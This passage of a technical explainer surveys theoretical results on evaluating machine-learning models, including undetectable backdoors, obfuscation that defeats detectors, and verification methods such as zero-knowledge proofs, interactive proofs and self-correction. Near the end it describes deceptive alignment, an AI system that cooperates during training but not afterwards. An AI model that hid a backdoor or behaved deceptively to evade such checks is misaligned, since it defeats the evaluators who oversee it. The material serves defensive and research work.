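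The comparison with images has become less convincing, because image generators now produce realistic pictures on demand. But a realistic picture may not be a random draw from the distribution that matters. A generator trained mostly on photographs from sunny places may produce few pictures of the snowy roads on which a self-driving car's classifier fails.

The reply about malice is stronger when someone claims to have a test that works for every program. A single family of programs that defeats the test refutes the claim, whatever the reason for writing them. It is weaker when someone claims only that a test works for networks trained in the usual way, since ordinary training does not run an obfuscator. For the theorem's conclusion to carry over to those networks, three things would have to hold:

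- Ordinary training sometimes produces networks that are right on the training examples and wrong on most or many other inputs.
- No efficient algorithm can distinguish the weights of these networks from the weights of good ones.
- The evaluator cannot get new inputs, or cannot find out their labels.

The first of these has happened, for example with the schizophrenia models that failed in other trials, and the third depends on the application. The proof provides no evidence for the second. A network's weights are hard to read, but they may not hide its behaviour as well as obfuscated code would.

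The closest result concerns *backdoors*, hidden mechanisms that let anyone with a secret key change a model's output. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes a proof that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone who inspects every weight. The proof relies on a cryptographic assumption and covers simple networks with one layer between input and output, in which training adjusts only the final weights. When the article appeared in 2023, it was not known whether the method extends to deep networks, where training adjusts all the weights. The result is evidence that weights can hide something without an obfuscator, but again only if the trainer intends it.

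### Why the theorem needs assumptions

If P equalled PSPACE, an efficient tester would always succeed. Proving strong spoofing without any assumption would therefore also prove that P and PSPACE differ, which complexity theorists have been unable to do.

For this construction, P = NP would be enough to help the tester. The tester could then efficiently determine whether the model outputs 0 on some valid input. This problem is in NP because such an input can be verified quickly.

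If P = NP, indistinguishability obfuscation would be easy. An obfuscator could replace each circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size that computes the same function, so any two circuits of equal size and identical behaviour would become the same circuit. Signatures, however, would be easy to forge. The theorem therefore needs secure signatures as well as obfuscation, because obfuscation alone does not provide the hardness it requires.

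### How well founded obfuscation is

For years, every proposed obfuscator depended on assumptions that its inventors had made up for the purpose, and other cryptographers showed that several of these were false. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, constructed one from four assumptions that cryptographers had introduced for other purposes:

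- *SXDH*. In each of two related groups, mathematical structures in which one can compute powers, nobody can distinguish gˣʸ from a random power of g, even after seeing gˣ and gʸ. Cryptographers have used this assumption since 2005.
- *Learning with errors*. Given many linear equations in the same secret numbers, where every right-hand side contains a small random error, nobody can distinguish the right-hand sides from random numbers. This also dates from 2005.
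- *Learning parity with noise*. The same holds if most of the equations are exact and a small fraction have an arbitrary error. The version over large number systems dates from 2009, but the underlying problem of decoding random codes goes back to the 1950s.
- *Local pseudorandom generators*. A generator of the same general kind as in Daniely and Vardi's proof about DNF formulas can stretch n bits to n^(1+τ) bits for some fixed τ above 0.

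The construction requires these problems to be harder than cryptographers usually assume. They must resist attackers whose running time is 2^(λᶜ), which eventually exceeds every polynomial in λ. Here λ is the security parameter, roughly the length of the keys, and c is some small positive constant. In 2022 the same three cryptographers published a construction that does not need learning with errors.

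So the theorem has a much firmer basis than it would have had a few years earlier, but any of its assumptions could still turn out to be false. A large quantum computer could compute x from gˣ, which would make SXDH false, and it could also break Lysyanskaya's signatures. To hold against a tester with a quantum computer, Moitra and colleagues' theorem would therefore need a different obfuscator and signature scheme.

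Cryptographers have not settled whether an obfuscator can withstand quantum attacks. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, call this the main open question in the field. Most attempts build on *lattices*, which are regular grids of points. Lattices underlie learning with errors, a problem that researchers believe is hard even for quantum computers. But Branco and colleagues note that all current lattice-based candidates need new, non-standard assumptions, many of which have already failed. Hsieh, Jain and Lin, in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, also report that attacks have exposed structural weaknesses in recent assumptions of this type, in which the attacker gets hints as well as the noisy equations.

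Branco and colleagues reduce the problem to obfuscating pseudorandom functions. If learning with errors is hard enough, anyone who can do this in a certain average-case sense can obfuscate all circuits. They do not show how to do it without a new assumption, so the question remains open.

### How practical obfuscation is

Existing obfuscators run in polynomial time but are far too slow to hide a model of any useful size. A research team at the Ethereum Foundation is trying to build a usable one. According to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, Zero Knowledge's notes on a podcast interview with two of the team's members, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A 4-bit function has only 16 possible inputs, so an evaluator could try them all. By comparison, each input in the example with 128-bit strings is more than 135 million bits long.

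The team's own account of an early version suggests that even large figures of this kind may be incomplete. In slides for a June 2025 workshop, *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*, Suegami (2025) reported that the program encrypted a fixed key instead of the whole circuit and could perform only linear operations on the encrypted data. The team also could not prove the security of the program's original pseudorandom function, and warned that its choice of parameters might be too optimistic.

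Individual steps of obfuscation have become much faster, but Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) still describe it as far from practical. Their paper *Diamond iO*, last revised in June 2026, replaces one of the slowest parts of earlier constructions with simple matrix multiplications. They estimate that this makes that part at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, and that it now accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the time needed to run an obfuscated program. Nearly all the remaining time goes into a decryption step that the new method does not remove. The method also relies on a new lattice assumption.

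Researchers who want to use obfuscation have also found it impractical. In *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026) design circuits for a signature scheme in which signing a message destroys the key. The scheme is secure only if parts of it are obfuscated. In the best construction they found, the obfuscated circuit grows only slightly faster in size than the original, but they judged even this too much overhead and left the obfuscation out. Moitra and colleagues' construction would require a developer to obfuscate a program that checks thousands of signatures on every input.

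## What can replace a test

An evaluator who cannot rely on testing a finished model has four other options. The evaluator can make the developer commit to a model before the test data exist, demand a proof that no available model was much better, use the model in a way that cancels its errors, or check each input as it arrives. Each option requires something that the tester in the spoofing game does not have.

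### Commit first, draw the test data afterwards

A developer can use two cryptographic tools to let an evaluator measure a model's true error without seeing the model's code. A *commitment* is a string the developer publishes that reveals nothing about the model but prevents the developer from later claiming that it stood for a different model. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

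Luck and colleagues combine the two in a protocol that they call commit-sample-prove:

1. The developer commits to its model.
2. The evaluator draws n fresh labelled examples and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model's error rate on these examples is at most t + δ.

Here t is the highest true error the evaluator will tolerate, and δ is a margin for chance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a model with a true error of at most t fails with probability at most 2 exp(−2nδ²), and a model with a true error above t + 2δ passes with at most the same probability. If t is 1 per cent, δ is one percentage point and there are 40,000 examples, the protocol accepts a model with a true error of 1 per cent or less with probability at least 99.9 per cent, and one with a true error above 3 per cent with probability at most 0.1 per cent. If δ is two points,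 10,000 examples are enough for the same probabilities.

After the audit, the developer can sell each answer with a proof that the committed model produced it. This stops the developer from passing the audit with a good model and then switching to one that is cheaper to run.

The guarantee depends on the developer committing to the model's weights before it sees the test data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes proofs for large language models, considers an auditor who checks a model's score on public text. The developer cannot swap the committed weights or overstate their score on that text. But if the developer knew the text before committing, the score is not evidence of how the model performs on new text. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found that six were at least partly vulnerable to developers who tailor their training data to the audit.

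The evaluator also needs a new set of examples for each model, because the developer sees them in step 2. Even with new examples each time, a developer who submits 100 bad models could have up to a 10 per cent chance of getting one through at the 0.1 per cent error rate. The evaluator should therefore limit the number of attempts or use more examples.

### What the proofs cost

South, Camuto and colleagues built a general tool for such proofs in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). It translates a model into a long list of arithmetic constraints and produces two keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them. For each input, the developer proves that weights with a published fingerprint produce the stated output. The last column of the table lists their proving times multiplied by 10,000.

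| Model | Weights | Time to prove one output | Time to check it | Proving key | 10,000 proofs in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB | 8.6 hours |
| Small recurrent network | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB | 4 days |
| Image generator | 1.07 million | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB | 16 days |
| Small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB | 322 days |

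Proving time depends mainly on how many operations the model performs, so the language model takes longer than the image generator despite having fewer weights. Each of the language model's outputs is also only a single token. The developer can make the proofs in parallel, but the proving key has to fit in memory, which South and colleagues found to be the main limit on model size.

Later systems are faster. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) reports proving times up to six times shorter than those of an earlier general-purpose system, and proofs at most a third the size of those from specialised systems. *zkComposer* (2026) measured another system, zkGPT, on a machine with 192 processor cores and 755 GB of memory. Proving an output for 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long as the 0.095 seconds needed to compute it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways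 to oversee AI systems in use, researchers have demonstrated such proofs for small models, but the overhead still rules them out for the largest ones.

South and colleagues suggest delivering answers immediately and proving only some of them later. If customers challenge 60 answers at random, and a different model produced 5 per cent of all answers, at least one challenge will expose the switch with 95 per cent probability. For the drug company, though, producing the proofs would be easier than collecting the test data. A machine could prove 10,000 answers from a small classifier in less than a day, but someone would also have to find 10,000 new patients and determine the right drug for each.

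An evaluator without new patients could instead ask for a proof about the training data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* uses a variant of sharpness, which the developer measures by repeatedly nudging the finished network's weights, using small random batches of training data, and recording how sharply the loss rises each time. For VGG-11, an image classifier, the proof took 89 minutes, whereas proving every step of training would have taken an estimated 118,671 hours (13.5 years). In the paper's experiments, the measure flagged overfitted networks and networks with planted faults that test accuracy and ordinary sharpness missed. However, the measure only correlates with generalisation, and the proof assumes that the developer could not forge the training data.

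### Making the developer prove that no better model exists

A model's measured error can be hard to judge because testing the model does not show whether another would do better. If a model is wrong about 40 per cent of new patients, the disease may be unpredictable, or the company supplying the model may be withholding a better one.

In 2021 Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff proposed that the developer should prove this to a verifier by answering its questions. They called the task *PAC verification*, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that the proof concerns a particular distribution and a particular class of models. The protocol must satisfy two conditions:

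- If the developer is honest, the verifier almost always ends up with a model whose true error is within ε of the lowest in the class.
- Whatever a dishonest developer sends, the verifier almost never accepts a model that is worse than this.

The protocol is useful if the verifier needs fewer examples than a learner would, or examples of a weaker kind. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) discusses a task in which the developer can make *queries*, which means choosing inputs and finding out their labels, while the verifier has a weaker form of access.

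For example, suppose the company has a laboratory that can determine the better drug for any combination of 100 markers, while the verifier has only random patients with their labels. All combinations are equally common. The models are rules of the form "drug A if the patient carries an odd number of markers from this subset". The company offers a rule that is right for 60 per cent of patients and claims that no rule of this form is right for 80 per cent.

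If even the best such rule makes mistakes, nobody knows an efficient way to find it from random patients alone, a problem called learning parity with noise. The laboratory makes it easy, because one can change a single marker in a profile and see whether the better drug changes. A rule that is right for 80 per cent of profiles is right for both profiles in at least 60 per cent of such pairs, so a majority vote over many pairs shows whether the marker belongs to the subset.

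The verifier can use the company's laboratory without trusting it.

1. It takes 57,000 of its labelled patients, 570 for each marker, and changes that marker in their profiles.
2. It mixes the altered profiles with the unaltered profiles of 500 other patients, whose labels it also knows, and sends the company the whole list in random order.
3. The company returns the better drug for every profile.
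4. If any of the 500 known labels is wrong, the verifier rejects.
5. Otherwise, it uses the majority votes to build a rule and measures that rule's accuracy on further patients. If a rule that is right for 80 per cent existed, this would almost certainly be it.

An altered random profile is just as random as an unaltered one, so the company cannot tell which answers the verifier can check. If it gave false answers for 1 per cent of the list, it would have only about a 0.7 per cent chance of getting all 500 known labels right. If it gave fewer false answers, the chance that any of the 100 majority votes would mislead the verifier is at most about 1 per cent.

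The verifier must keep its patients secret from the developer. In the spoofing game, the developer and tester hold the same training examples, so a dishonest developer would know which questions to answer truthfully.

In other cases the verifier needs as much data as a learner, even with the developer's help. Suppose there are only two models, one that recommends drug A to everyone and one that recommends drug B to everyone, and one of the drugs is better for 55 per cent of patients. A learner needs about 270 random labelled patients to pick the better drug with 95 per cent probability. Now suppose the developer offers to prove that drug A is better. If drug B were better, a dishonest developer could still send exactly the messages that an honest one would send if drug A were better. The verifier can distinguish these situations only by using data from its own patients, so it also needs about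 270 of them. For the same reason, a verifier with no data of its own can't verify anything about the labels, however long it questions the developer.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* reports that Mutreja and Shafer extended the idea from learning to more general statistical algorithms. The protocols in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* cover certain classes of yes/no functions, so an evaluator needs a class with a known protocol. The guarantee is also relative to the best model in the class. If that model is wrong for 40 per cent of patients, the verified model may be as well.

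### Repairing a model without finding its faults

When a model is right on most inputs but the evaluator cannot find the ones it gets wrong, the evaluator can still get correct answers for certain targets. It does this by querying the model on inputs other than the one it cares about and deriving the answer from the outputs. Computer scientists developed this technique, called *self-correction*, in the 1980s, and Moitra and colleagues use a version of it to correct programs for permanents.

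The simplest case is a linear function, for which f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). It follows that

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

Suppose f(x) is the remainder of 7x after division by 101, and a program that should compute f might be wrong at x = 5. To get f(5) without running the program on 5, we can pick a random number r from 0 to 100, say 60, and run the program on r and 5 + r. If it returns 16 for 60 and 51 for 65, the difference is 51 − 16 = 35, which equals 7 · 5.

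Because r is random, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. If the program is wrong on a fraction e of inputs, the probability that either of its two answers is wrong is at most 2e. With e = 15 per cent, the difference is therefore right at least 70 per cent of the time. Repeating this with 101 random choices of r and taking the most common result reduces the probability of a wrong answer to at most 0.03 per cent. This holds for every x, including any for which a dishonest developer made the program give a wrong answer.

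The same method works for the rules about odd numbers of markers. To find the right drug for a patient, the evaluator picks a random profile and makes a second one from it by flipping each marker that the patient carries. The patient should get drug A if the model recommends different drugs for the two profiles, and drug B otherwise. Suppose the company's model follows the true rule except that it harms 1 per cent of patients. Both recommendations are then right at least 98 per cent of the time. A majority vote over a few dozen random profiles gives even the harmed patients the right drug, although nobody knows who they are.

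Self-correction cannot fix a model that is wrong half the time. If the model's answers are coin flips, comparing two of them gives another coin flip, and a majority vote over many comparisons is no better. A model that follows the wrong rule perfectly also has a true error of 1/2, because any two different rules of this kind disagree on exactly half of all profiles. Such a model may look flawless, but self-correction returns the wrong rule's answer every time. The method already fails at a true error of 25 per cent, because a model can disagree with each of two rules on a quarter of all profiles, and nothing in the model then indicates which rule is the target.

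### Repairing learned models

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, extends self-correction to machine learning. In one example, a tax authority buys a model that detects fraudulent returns with 90 per cent accuracy, but the seller has secretly made it approve certain people's returns. Repairing the model requires only querying it. The repaired model must give essentially the same answers whichever sufficiently accurate model the seller supplied, so the seller gains nothing by choosing a particular one.

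The repair requires the model to be accurate on average, which the evaluator can check with fresh labelled examples. It also requires the target to belong to a suitable family, which the evaluator usually has to assume. The paper covers three such families.

For nearly linear functions of n real numbers, the formula for f(x) above does not work directly, because x + r may fall outside the range of valid inputs. The repair picks two random points on a line through x, each distributed like an ordinary input, and extends the model's predictions along the line to x. It does this several times and takes the median. The number of queries does not depend on n, and the repair needs no labelled examples, whereas learning such a function from scratch takes at least on the order of n labelled examples. But extending the line magnifies errors, so for the repaired value to be within δ of the right one,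 the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, which is δ/2,000 for 100 variables. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a second method requires the model to be accurate only to within about δ/n^(1/10), but it uses some labelled examples.

For functions that are nearly polynomials of degree d, the repair uses d + 1 points on the line. Errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)ᵈ, which is about 700 million for n = 100 variables and d = 3.

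*Yes/no functions that depend mainly on a few parities.* A parity records whether an input contains an odd number of ones in a given subset of positions. The repair queries the model to find out which parities matter, then uses fresh labelled examples to estimate their weights, which gives a complete new model. This works, for example, for decision trees with at most log₂ n questions per input. The repair takes polynomial time, while the standard way to learn such trees from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps, or 10³⁰ for n = 1,000. However, the repair requires the original model to be wrong on at most about one input in n², or one in a million for n = 1,000, up to a constant factor.

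Such a repair would work for a disease whose best treatment followed one of these patterns, but not for a target with no structure, like the table of coin flips.

### Checking each input at the time of use

A hospital doesn't need to know whether a model has a fault somewhere, only whether it can trust the answer for the patient in front of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study whether a detector can flag the inputs on which someone has tampered with a model. They define a game between an attacker and a defender:

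1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D and an original model f from a given class.
2. Chance draws an input x* from D, the *trigger*.
3. The attacker chooses another model f* from the class. It must differ from f on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input or f* with the trigger. The defender sees the model's full code, may draw further inputs from D, and must say which case it is in.

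The class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some detector wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The defender gets no correct labels, because the model labels all further inputs.

The random trigger is essential. Suppose each model in the class answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger, it could start with the model that answers 1 on the trigger and move the 1 to another random input. The defender would then receive the same kind of pair in both cases, a model and an input on which that model answers 0.

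With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on how rich the class is, as measured by its VC dimension v. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is 1 minus a quantity proportional to vε, or 1/2 if that is higher. The detector works by learning:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) inputs and label them with the suspect model.
2. Use them to predict the label of the input in question.
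3. Repeat this many times with new inputs, and raise the alarm if most predictions differ from the suspect model's own answer.

With ε at one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs. Each has at most a 20 per cent chance of containing an input whose answer the attacker changed, so most samples are clean. If v is 10, a prediction from a clean sample is wrong with probability at most 10/200,000. With enough repetitions, the detector then wins at least 99.98 per cent of the time. A larger sample would give better predictions but would more often contain altered answers.

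This fails if the class is too rich. If the class contains every function of ten markers, the attacker can change the recommended drug for one of the 1,024 profiles, and the other 1,023 answers give no information about the change.

### Learnability and obfuscation

The detector takes exponential time in general, but Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient detector exists if an efficient algorithm can learn every model in the class from random examples, whatever their distribution, and ε is below one over some fixed polynomial. An evaluator who could learn the class could also learn the target from enough correct labels, but the detector is useful because it doesn't need correct labels.

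The reverse does not hold. Any two of 2ⁿ random functions of n bits typically disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no nearly identical model to switch to. Detection is therefore trivial, even though learning is hard. The proof assumes that all programs can consult a shared random function, but Christiano and colleagues conjecture that one-way functions are enough.

Decision trees are a more natural example, in which detection is much faster than learning. The detector needs no examples. It runs the tree on the input and flags the input if it passes through unusually many questions before reaching an endpoint. Suppose a tree has 1,000 possible endpoints and all inputs are equally likely. A random input reaches an endpoint more than 20 questions deep with probability at most 1,000/2²¹, or 0.05 per cent. If the trigger's endpoint were at most 20 questions deep in both the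 original and the altered tree, the two trees would disagree on at least one input in 2⁴⁰. If the attacker may change the answer only on a smaller fraction of inputs, the trigger must reach a deeper endpoint in at least one of the trees. It is very unlikely to do so in the original tree, so it almost always does so in the altered tree, where the detector flags it.

Looking for unusual activity inside a model does not always work. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula that is wrong on a single input. Random inputs often produce each combination of signals that can occur at any one step of the formula, so no single step shows an unusual combination on the input where the formula is wrong.

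For programs in general, obfuscation can prevent any efficient detector from doing noticeably better than guessing at whether a model has been altered, even if the detector has the trigger. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. The original model is an obfuscated pseudorandom function. The altered model contains a modified key that works on every input except the trigger, where the model returns a wrong answer from a stored bit. The proof compares both with a third program, which has the modified key but stores the right bit. This program behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It is also indistinguishable from the altered model, because the modified key gives no usable information about which bit is right. An efficient detector therefore can't tell the original from the altered model.

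Ordinary training does not produce such programs, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (ICML 2026) proves that some faults planted in a network cannot be detected even with full access to its weights.

Christiano and colleagues are interested in these faults as a model of *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system cooperates during training but not when it recognises that training is over. They point out that such a system need not use a random trigger. They also distrust detectors based on learning here, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They have more hope for methods that examine how a model reaches its answer, like the check on decision trees. An evaluator with a record of the whole training process might succeed even against an obfuscated model.

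Input-by-input detection only protects a model that differs from a good original on a tiny fraction of inputs. A coin-flip model has no such original, and even the drug company's subtler fraud affects too many patients. If it affects 1 per cent of them (ε = 0.01) and the VC dimension is 10, the learning detector's guarantee is too weak to be useful, but 300 fresh labelled patients would probably include someone the model harms.

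### Which option fits which shortage

The best choice depends on what the evaluator lacks.

| Missing resource | Option | What the evaluator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the code | Commit, then reveal | Fresh labelled examples that the developer sees only after committing |
| Computing time | Interactive proof | Labelled examples that the developer does not know, and a class with a suitable protocol |
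| Computing time, and access to the code | Self-correction | A target with known structure, and enough labelled examples to confirm that the model is accurate |
| Labels | Checking each input | The code, new unlabelled inputs, and good reason to think that the model was right almost everywhere before any tampering |
| New inputs | None of the four in general | A short description of the model, for a description-length certificate |

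An evaluator who can get new inputs but no labels can conclude little, because input-by-input checks assume that the original model is good. Even a few dozen labels would help, since they are enough to rule out a model that does no better than a coin flip.

A shortage of inputs is harder to make up for. Self-correction and the check on decision trees can work without a supply of real inputs only if the evaluator knows the distribution well enough to generate its own. In Moitra and colleagues' cryptographic construction, nobody can generate these inputs without the secret key.
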